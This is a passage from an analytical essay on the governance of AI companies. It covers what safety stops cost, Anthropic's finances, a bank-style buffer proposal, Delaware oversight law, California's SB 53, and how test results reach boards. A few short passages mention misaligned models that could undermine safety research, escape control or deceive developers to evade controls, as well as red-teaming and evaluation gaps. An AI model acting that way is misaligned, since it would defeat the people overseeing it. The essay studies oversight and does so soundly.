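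months available = (cash − lenders' minimum) ÷ (spending − revenue) = (30 − 15) ÷ (6 − 3) = 5

If the restart condition is 30 days of outside testing and the model passes, the stop costs $2 billion in lost revenue, which the company can afford. If the model fails and needs six months of retraining, the company breaks its covenant before it can restart. Its lenders could then demand repayment, and well before that, managers would start looking for reasons to restart. The company may also have less than five months, because some customers will not come back and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money. With a 60% cut in revenue, it would have less than four months.

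The board therefore has to arrange the money before a breach if it wants the stop to last. It has several ways to buy time:

| Arrangement | Months available |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| An extra $9 billion in reserve | 8 |
| A right to suspend a quarter of spending | 10 |
| A lenders' minimum of $9 billion during a stop | 7 |
| All three | 20 |

A reserve is the simplest option, as long as the board bars management from spending it on anything else. Each year, it costs the company the difference between what the money could have earned elsewhere and the interest it earns in the reserve. If that difference is 10 percentage points, a $9 billion reserve costs $900 million a year.

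Flexible computing contracts could reduce what an AI company owes during a stop. Most of its committed spending goes on computing, and a supplier might agree to suspend some of those payments in return for a higher price. A 10% premium on $1.5 billion a month would be $1.8 billion a year, which is twice the cost of the reserve but would provide five extra months instead of the reserve's three. The company could also resell the computing time, but the most likely buyer is a rival, which might use it to train the same kind of model.

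Lenders would want protection against a company that calls an ordinary slump a safety stop. They could make the lower minimum depend on outside testers confirming that the company breached an abort threshold.

Executive pay affects how hard managers look for a way around a stop. The neatest fix is to exclude the stop's effect from the bonus calculation. If the yearly revenue target is $60 billion and a three-month stop reduces revenue by $6 billion, the target becomes $54 billion. A reward for stopping would encourage needless stops, and a reward for a year without breaches would encourage easy tests. Shares are a bigger problem, because an executive with $500 million of shares loses $100 million if the price falls by a fifth, and no bonus adjustment will make up for that. Requiring executives to hold their shares for years would help a little, because the current price would matter less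 to them.

### Anthropic's finances and risk factors

Anthropic's monthly figures are close to the invented company's, but it has far more cash. It averaged about $5.7 billion a month in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when its quarterly revenue rose to $16.96 billion from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, apparently not counting the underwriters' option to buy extra shares.

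Third-quarter expenses included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching program. Excluding those charges, Anthropic was spending about $5.2 billion a month. If a stop cut its revenue by 40%, it would lose about $1.8 billion a month, and $146.6 billion would last nearly seven years. This estimate leaves out investment in equipment and any growth in spending, so the money would run out sooner. Still, a lack of cash would be a poor excuse for refusing to stop for a few months in 2026.

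Financial commitments could later become a better excuse for avoiding abort thresholds. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

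Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending however little its customers use, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's rate. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. So a stop that halted growth for a year could badly hurt its finances even if few existing customers left. Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would reduce the losses if the contracts still required payment for a model it had withdrawn.

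Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than long-term ones. It plans to replace them as cheaper capacity becomes available. This makes financial sense, but short-term computing is also the easiest to drop during a stop. It costs about $1.7 billion a month, nearly as much as the monthly loss in the calculation above, so a stop will save much less money once Anthropic has replaced it.

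Anthropic's financing could also make a stop more expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year. The public versions black out Google's revenue targets, so outsiders cannot work out how long a stop would have to last before it put Google's funding at risk. Anthropic's directors can, and they should do so before they have to decide whether to stop.

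Anthropic's prospectus gives its revenue to the nearest million dollars but describes catastrophic risk mostly in words. Risk factors fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. It warns that the company's models, which now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, could undermine that work or escape the company's controls if they are misaligned. It also warns that "no single insurer" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and that the whole industry may not either. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the document has little on the risks to everyone else. This is true, but a prospectus exists to warn investors, so the complaint is an argument for a second document covering those other risks.

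One safety threshold appeared beside the financial figures. In the November amendment that added the third-quarter results, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Eight days later, it announced that it had. Securities law requires companies to update investors on material risks, and here that requirement produced a rough version of joint reporting. Investors learned that a threshold was close, but they would have needed a cost estimate to know how it would affect them financially.

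Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was understating how much it would sacrifice for safety, but also that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally decided to delay a training run by six weeks. That decision fits the first view better than the second, although six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company with that much cash.

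Anthropic has faced greater consequences for a different kind of safety decision, its refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose. Those uses could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" and put off customers. This is decent evidence that its leaders will give up some revenue on principle. But they could define exactly what they were refusing and knew who was asking, whereas a decision to stop at an abort threshold would depend on an uncertain test and could cost far more. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University as saying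 that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

### A proposal for bank-style buffers

A board can see its own company's tests but not its rivals'. If criminals find a way around one model's safeguards, the same trick may work on several others, and no single board would know. Bank regulators faced a similar problem before 2008, when they checked each bank separately and missed risks that many banks shared. Most countries afterward strengthened macroprudential rules, which address risks to the whole financial system.

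*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes an equivalent for models that AI companies use internally. Companies often run their most capable systems this way, with little outside regulation. The first part of the proposal is an early warning system. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would rank the findings and pass each one to a group of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. The groups would agree on their responses beforehand, such as cutting a model off from the network. The clearinghouse would also look for patterns, such as the same trick working at two companies.

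The second part is a set of buffers. A bank's buffer is capital, while an AI company's would be extra testing, outside audits and restrictions on what a model may do. Their size would depend on three measures, the first of which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level anywhere in the industry. Mehta's example is an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The system uses these upper values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. That puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

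The second measure counts hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with more access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
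| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The agent falls short of the 1,000 weighted hours that the strictest tier requires. It also scores 0.62 on the third measure, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, which is below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to stop it from writing to a software pipeline until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an outside evaluation. All the levels are illustrative.

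These measures would normally track recent trends, and requirements would tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly. If a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, controls could tighten immediately. Combining the two makes sense because trends are harder to game and thresholds allow a faster response.

The best idea in the proposal is to use the upper end of an uncertain range, and a board could adopt it now. If testers had only limited access to a model, the board report could show the worst score consistent with their results, which would give management a reason to grant more access. Mehta also adapts a banking safeguard against gaming. International rules stop banks from using their own models to push risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Under the proposal, AI companies would have to publish their own estimate of compute at risk beside one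 based on standard tables, so that anyone could see the gap.

The measures themselves are weaker. Because autonomy is measured relative to the industry's most autonomous system, a rival's progress can make an unchanged model look safer. If someone released a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the agent's autonomy score would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute at risk would halve. Multiplying the factors also lets a low value offset a high one, which is the common currency problem again. A powerful model in a sealed test environment would otherwise score close to zero, so Mehta adds a minimum value for reach.

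The company could easily meet the red-team requirement without bringing in any more outside testers. The agent needs 412 more weighted hours of testing, which company staff could supply in 1,373 ordinary hours, or about nine people working for a month. Mehta treats the weights as placeholders and would discount repeated tests of the same weakness. A board could require a minimum number of hours from independent testers.

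The proposal also needs a government willing to run it. Mehta suggests two American agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither has the power to require these reports or enforce the buffers, so the system would begin as a voluntary trial. A later government could use it for surveillance or to punish companies it disliked. To reduce this danger, Mehta would limit the data companies hand over and require legislators to renew the system periodically.

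Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking is limited because auditors have no balance sheet for a model's abilities, markets do not constantly reprice the danger it poses, and capabilities can change within weeks. The framework might therefore import "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance. Mehta proposes treating the measures as hypotheses and testing them in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model. This is reasonable for a trial, but it does not yet justify letting the scores decide whether a model runs.

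Banks and AI companies also differ in what can be done after a disaster. When a bank's buffers run out, a central bank can lend it money and limit the damage. No institution can limit the damage from a model that has escaped its developer's control, so an AI company has to stop earlier than a bank would.

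## The legal duty to oversee

Delaware law does not require an AI company's board to set an abort threshold. The closest rule is the duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and to act on serious warnings. Shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty, and the directors may have to pay damages personally. These claims rarely succeed unless the company has broken a law. The duty's effect on AI companies therefore depends largely on whether a statute requires them to follow their own safety frameworks, as a California statute has since January 2026.

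### How the duty developed

The duty takes its common name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance and business performance reaches the board. He expected few shareholders to win on this basis, and called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in Ervine's *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

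Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in Stone v. Ritter in 2006. It held that directors break the rule if they fail to set up any system of reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the problems it reveals. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though employees had not followed it.

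The court also treated a breach as disloyalty rather than carelessness. A Delaware company can add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no clause can excuse disloyalty. This makes a claim more dangerous for directors. It is also harder to prove, because shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job.

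The next major case began in 2015 with a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no rule that management report on it and no regular time to discuss it. The company argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that these were management's actions and that the directors had apparently made no effort of their own to oversee food safety. The court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

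Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee in charge of aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. Management's occasional reports focused on production schedules and costs. Employees could complain about safety to their managers, but no system carried those complaints to the directors, who could overrule management. Zurn also let shareholders argue that the first crash was a red flag, a warning clear enough to demand action, and that the board had ignored it by treating the crash largely as a public relations problem. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and a new board committee on safety.

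In 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty to officers in a case where shareholders accused McDonald's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. He held that officers must set up reporting within their own areas and pass serious warnings upward. At an AI company, a head of safety who hid a dangerous test score could therefore be liable even if the directors never learned of it. A few weeks later, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received.

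### Why few claims succeed

An oversight claim belongs to the company, because the company lost the money. Shareholders who want to pursue it must normally ask the board first, and boards seldom agree to sue their own members. To skip that step, shareholders must show in detail, before they can question witnesses, that at least half the directors could not judge the request fairly, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Their main evidence comes from a right to inspect company records. Delaware limited that right in 2025 mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders usually could not get a worried engineer's messages about a test.

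Plaintiffs must then show that the directors acted in bad faith. Gross negligence is not enough, so a director who tries to oversee a risk but does it badly has still met the duty.

Boeing's second oversight case shows how much a board is protected by making an effort to oversee safety. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Eight people had minor injuries, and shareholders sued again. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The shareholders listed 95 pages of alleged red flags, nearly all from the board's and committee's own papers.

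A report must meet four conditions to count as a red flag, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). It must reach the directors, and it must point to illegality or a coming disaster clearly enough that the need to act is evident. The directors must consciously ignore it, and it must be closely connected to the harm that follows. Zurn found that most of Boeing's reports were at best "yellow flags" about general risks. Some were fairly alarming. In 2023 management told directors that its work on a problem with false or mistaken manufacturing records had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no need for the board to step in, because management was working on the problem.

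This rule is sensible for ordinary factory problems, because boards would ask for less thorough reports if thorough ones made directors liable. It is less reassuring for abort thresholds. A board could hear every quarter that a model was still over its limit and that management had a plan, and the directors would have a good defense while the model stayed on sale.

### Business risk and legal risk

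Citigroup shareholders sued the bank's directors after it lost billions of dollars on mortgage investments, arguing that the directors had missed clear signs of trouble in the housing market. In 2009 Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He thought watching for business risk was "fundamentally different" from watching for illegal conduct, because companies make money by taking risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out is poorly placed to say whether taking it was reasonable.

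Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock took the same view of SolarWinds in 2022. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to break into customers' networks, including those of federal agencies. Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that the directors broke a law or acted in bad faith. He noted that no Delaware case had ever imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine "an extreme hypothetical" in which one might. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

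*Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) explains why courts treat lawbreaking differently from ordinary business risk. A statute is a command, and consciously disregarding it looks like bad faith. No such command governs ordinary business risk, because directors are free to choose among lawful strategies. The inattention of Silicon Valley Bank's board therefore falls outside the duty in practice, although it may have hurt shareholders as much as lawbreaking would have.

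According to the Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an AI catastrophe looks like the extreme hypothetical Glasscock had in mind, and that may be right. The Safra Center also reads his opinion as suggesting that a risk can be mission critical when only voluntary standards cover it. But this rests on a passing remark in a case that shareholders lost, so it would be unwise for directors to fear it much or for the public to rely on it.

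### Does self-improving AI already expose boards?

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a blog post from March 2026, argues that boards already face liability if their companies use AI that improves itself. To qualify, a system must make lasting changes to the mechanisms that improve it, each round of changes must make the next more effective, and people must approve few of them. The argument has four premises:

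1. Companies are already building and using such systems.
2. For these companies, keeping the systems safe and controllable is mission critical.
3. Systems become impossible to oversee because of design choices, such as switching off permanent logs to improve performance, so the failure is deliberate.
4. Controllability is a matter of safety and legal compliance rather than business risk.

If all of this is true, a board that never asked for reports on controllability may have acted in bad faith.

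Companies probably do not yet use systems that meet all three conditions. The post cites public statements by Dario Amodei and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. But when Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, it relied on expectations about future models. Research can also speed up a great deal while people still approve each important change. The post also gives the example of a logistics company whose routing software rewrites its own scheduling code overnight, but that software may get better at scheduling trucks without getting better at improving itself.

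Controllability is easier to accept as mission critical at a company as focused on AI as Anthropic. But this would not be enough for shareholders to win an oversight claim, because they lost the SolarWinds case even though the judge treated cybersecurity as mission critical.

The argument is weakest where it moves from deliberate design to bad faith. An engineering team that keeps fewer logs to save money has made a deliberate choice, but courts usually leave decisions about spending to the company. Bad faith depends on what the directors knew. The post later acknowledges that the case is strongest if directors were told that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead anyway. That claim is reasonable but covers far fewer boards.

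Whether controllability is a legal matter depends on the company. California's act imposes a legal obligation on the largest developers. For other companies, the post advises the chief lawyer to present controllability to the board as a compliance and safety issue. This may make directors take it more seriously, but calling a risk a compliance issue does not create a legal obligation. The post also suggests that the logistics company could be a cleaner test case than a frontier developer. That seems backward, since the logistics company's shareholders would have no AI statute to cite.

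Patrick Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, goes further and argues that the duty applies as soon as a company decides to deploy AI in an important function. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), the law professor Pierluigi Matera concludes more cautiously that AI changes how directors prove good faith but not the legal standard. He adds that a fall in the number of alerts can be as worrying as a spike, because it may mean the monitoring has failed. These are all still predictions, because no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

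### Laws that make a safety framework binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow frameworks that also cover the risk from models they use only internally, and they must regularly send summaries of the internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer generally has 15 days to report it.

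A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The company, rather than its directors, pays the fine. The Stanford post attributes these penalties to the Office of Emergency Services, but only California's attorney general can sue for them.

SB 53 mostly lets companies decide their boards' role. The one useful exception is that large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with directors at least once a quarter. Boeing's board lacked this kind of channel before the 737 MAX crashes.

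New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been a legal abort threshold even for companies that had not set their own, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

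The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms from such models. The EU's code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply, and it is much more specific than either American law about who does what. A company that signs the code assigns four jobs:

- A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body oversees how the company handles systemic risk.
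- Senior managers in research and products own the risks from their models.
- An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work.
- Internal audit or a similar unit tells the overseers whether the system is adequate.

Banks divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta has refused. Signing is voluntary, so a company that departs from the code has not automatically broken the law. It must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

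| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

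At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic's maximum fine under the EU law would be about $2 billion.

### The same breach with and without SB 53

Suppose the invented company described earlier, which sets its stop level at 67 on a virus-making test, finds that its best-selling model scores 68. Withdrawing the model would cut revenue by $2 billion a month. Management keeps selling it and tells the board a week later. The directors discuss the score, decide that the test is probably too cautious, and let sales continue.

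If this had happened in 2025, no American law would have required the company to follow its framework. The board clearly had a reporting system, since the score reached it, so shareholders would have to argue that the directors ignored a red flag. The score was closely connected to the risk of a biological attack, but it would not help shareholders if criminals instead used the model to shut down a power grid. It also did not point to a broken law, and the opinions Zurn quotes differ on whether a warning of disaster is enough without a legal violation. Some cover a company "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", while others require an obvious legal violation. The directors would also reply that they discussed the score and made a decision, so they had not ignored it. They would probably win, even if the decision turned out terribly.

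The shareholders might do better with a securities claim. If the company had told investors that it always stopped at its thresholds, it might have broken securities law, which applies to false statements about anything important to investors. After the door plug accident, a federal judge let securities claims against Boeing proceed, while Zurn dismissed the oversight claims.

If the same events happened in December 2026, and the threshold appeared in the framework the company published under SB 53, the company would break the law by continuing to sell the model. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly deter it alone, because sales of $2 billion a month bring in that much about every 22 minutes. SB 53 does not specify whether each day counts as a separate violation. If each day did, a month of maximum fines would total $30 million, or 1.5% of that month's sales.

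The illegality itself matters much more to the directors, because their wide freedom to take risks does not extend to breaking the law for profit. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose managers had flouted mine safety rules, the court wrote that directors cannot be loyal to a company "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law". The same decision, about the same model with the same test score, could therefore make directors personally liable in 2026 when it probably would not have in 2025.

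The directors would still have several ways to avoid liability. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so they could raise the stop level before continuing. They could also order management to fix the problem and wait, as Boeing's directors did with the manufacturing records. Zurn quotes an earlier opinion that distinguishes sharply between "imperfect compliance and purposeful lawbreaking", and a board with a plan on file would claim that its conduct was only imperfect compliance.

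A company can also keep firm promises out of the document that binds it. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Even in a binding framework, a commitment to "strongly consider pausing" would be almost impossible to violate. A statute that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones, unless it also requires them to state a threshold at which they will stop.

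Directors of a frontier developer would make a serious mistake if they tried to avoid liability by not asking for scores on tests for dangerous abilities. Those tests are about as central to the company's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's, and SB 53 now supplies the legal duty. Bubb and Cohen point out that not asking is rational when a risk is peripheral to the business, because a board that sets up no reporting leaves shareholders with little evidence.

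Even a successful claim might recover little. If the model caused no harm, the company might have lost only the fine and its legal bills, and the directors could argue that the extra revenue outweighed both. Bubb and Cohen want courts to ignore such gains when calculating damages. If the model helped cause a pandemic, the company's loss could be enormous, but the damages would go to the company, not directly to the victims.

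### What public benefit status adds

A public benefit corporation's wider duty does little to help an oversight claim. Such a claim requires bad faith, and under Delaware's statute, directors without a conflict of interest do not act in bad faith merely by failing to balance the three interests properly, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict under the statute, so directors whose wealth depends heavily on the share price can still have this protection.

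The charter could help shareholders because directors of a company with a stated purpose like Anthropic's can hardly argue that catastrophic risk is peripheral. But shareholders would still have to show a court a violation of law or clear evidence of bad faith. Those with a large enough stake can also sue over the balancing duty. A judge might then order the directors to reconsider a decision, but probably would not tell them what to decide.

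### The trial of Meta's directors

On 16 July 2025 shareholders of Meta took its directors to trial over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that it was "perhaps" Delaware's first oversight trial to involve a director of a public company. The shareholders accused the directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. Facebook had been under a federal order on privacy since 2012, which gave the shareholders a legal basis that many AI cases would lack.

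The two sides settled after one day of testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million, less than 3% of their claim. Insurers are contributing, and the money goes to Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). The directors did not have to admit wrongdoing, and Zuckerberg did not have to testify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Because the case settled, the court never ruled on what directors must do when they receive repeated warnings.

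Still, the suit was unpleasant for the defendants. Scott+Scott, a law firm that represented the shareholders, counts 37 depositions and more than 9 million pages of documents over seven years in its *Case Study*. The judge also penalized Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, for destroying emails. A director of an AI company may reasonably fear that kind of scrutiny more than the damages. But a seven-year suit is far too slow to affect what happens to a particular model, which the company will have replaced many times by then.

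### Has the doctrine grown too large?

Critics mean different things when they say the duty of oversight has grown too large. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, analyzed every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and concluded that the duty's reputation has outgrown its reach. Lawyers and scholars treat it as a major threat to directors, while courts apply it modestly. If so, directors of AI companies may be more careful than the law requires. That extra care would be good for the public, and a few more rulings like the second Boeing decision may make it a legal requirement.

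In December 2025, Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a claim against a director who had sexually harassed employees, because employment law already provided a remedy. She warned that extending directors' duties too far would create "doctrinal sprawl" and could turn a breakroom fistfight into a breach of loyalty. Weeks later, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick declined to follow her in a case about sexual misconduct at eXp Realty, and let oversight claims against its directors proceed. Will's decision was on appeal in August 2026. The outcome may not matter much for AI, because Will would still hold directors responsible for abusing the powers of their office, and a board uses those powers when it knowingly lets a company break its safety framework.

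Bubb and Cohen argue almost the opposite, that the modern duty has made boards less accountable for business risk. Before 1996, shareholders could challenge a board's inattention as gross negligence. Now courts treat it as a question of loyalty, require proof of bad faith and seldom find any unless someone has broken the law. Lawyers read these cases and advise directors that the duty does not cover business risk. Allen had hoped that his opinion would improve how boards act even if few directors ever lost a case.

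They propose splitting the duty in two. One part would require reasonable systems for reporting major business risks, and courts would review those systems for gross negligence. The other would cover legal compliance, whether or not the legal risk was central to the business. The part about business risk would matter most to AI companies where no statute applies, because a court could still fault a board that never asked whether its models might escape control. Most charters would still excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the benefit would come mainly from what judges said and how company lawyers changed their advice.

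## What directors are told, and who checks it

The duty of oversight does little good at a company where bad news doesn't reach the board, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. At an AI company, a dangerous test result has to pass through several people before the board sees it. Most of them want the model to succeed, and each can change what the directors read.

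### From the test to the board

Suppose the invented company that must stop at 67 on its virus-making test has trained a model that would score 68 if tested accurately, and the testers send their results only to their manager, not to the board chair.

| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Testers run the test | With four days until launch, they never find the prompts that bring out the model's best work, and it scores 58. |
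| Graders mark the answers | They disagree about several answers and settle on the lower mark. |
| The testers' manager writes a summary | "68, above the stop level" becomes "close to the threshold, with more testing under way". |
| The head of safety reviews it | A retest takes two weeks, and the paper waits for it. |
| Executives discuss it | They add a paragraph on how capable rivals' models are. |
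| Staff assemble the board's papers | The score ends up on page 140. |
| Directors meet | The item comes last, and they have ten minutes for it. |

If each of these seven steps had a 90% chance of leaving the warning intact, the directors would get a clear warning only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A second route to the board, such as an outside tester or a worried employee, would raise this to 74% even if it had only a 50% chance of getting through, provided the two routes fail independently. But both routes would fail if the test itself missed the danger, because everyone would pass on the same reassuring score.

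Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. In its February 2026 report, it concluded that the risk from AI automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff about their use of its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this conclusion and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. A director who read only the conclusion would have been right to feel reassured, but would not have known that the survey was weak support for it.

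In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). The company had missed the gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A stricter rule on telling the board would not have helped during those months, because nobody had found the problem.

### Who owns the risk and who challenges it

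Most listed companies organize this work with the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is a separate risk function that gives those teams expert help and also monitors and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and tells the board whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. The EU's code of practice divides the work in a similar way.

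Critics have attacked the model, and JPMorgan's losses show one way it can fail. The risk manager who dismissed an accurate loss estimate as "garbage" worked inside the office that was making the trades. Safety testers at an AI company are in a similar position if they report to a head of research who has a launch date to meet.

A chief risk officer leads a company's risk function, and large American banks must have one. The role is of little use unless the officer has no sales or launch targets and can go to the directors without the chief executive's permission. It also helps if only the board can dismiss the officer. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, who is also a co-founder (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A co-founder is hard to intimidate, which is useful in someone who may have to oppose a launch. But a bank would hesitate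 to give the job to someone who had helped build the business and presumably owned a good deal of it.

Whistleblower channels let employees bypass all of these people. Reports through the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires can take three months to reach directors, which is a long delay if the report concerns a model that customers are using. Anonymity also offers limited protection, since perhaps six employees know a given test score and their manager can guess which of them complained. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive such reports. Its staff answer to the board and could check a complaint against the company's records without revealing who made it.

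### The case for internal audit

Schuett uses "internal audit" only for the third line, a permanent team that is independent of senior management and usually reports to the board's audit committee. People often use the term more broadly, for any check a company runs on itself. The audit team would normally leave the virus test to others and check that the testers followed their plan, that the score in the board's papers matched the one in the testers' records, and that management stopped when its policy required it to.

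Schuett argues that AI companies need internal auditors more than most companies do. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, models can spread quickly, and their risks are hard to assess. AI companies also don't seem to follow established practice in risk governance. Internal auditors could find controls that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger.

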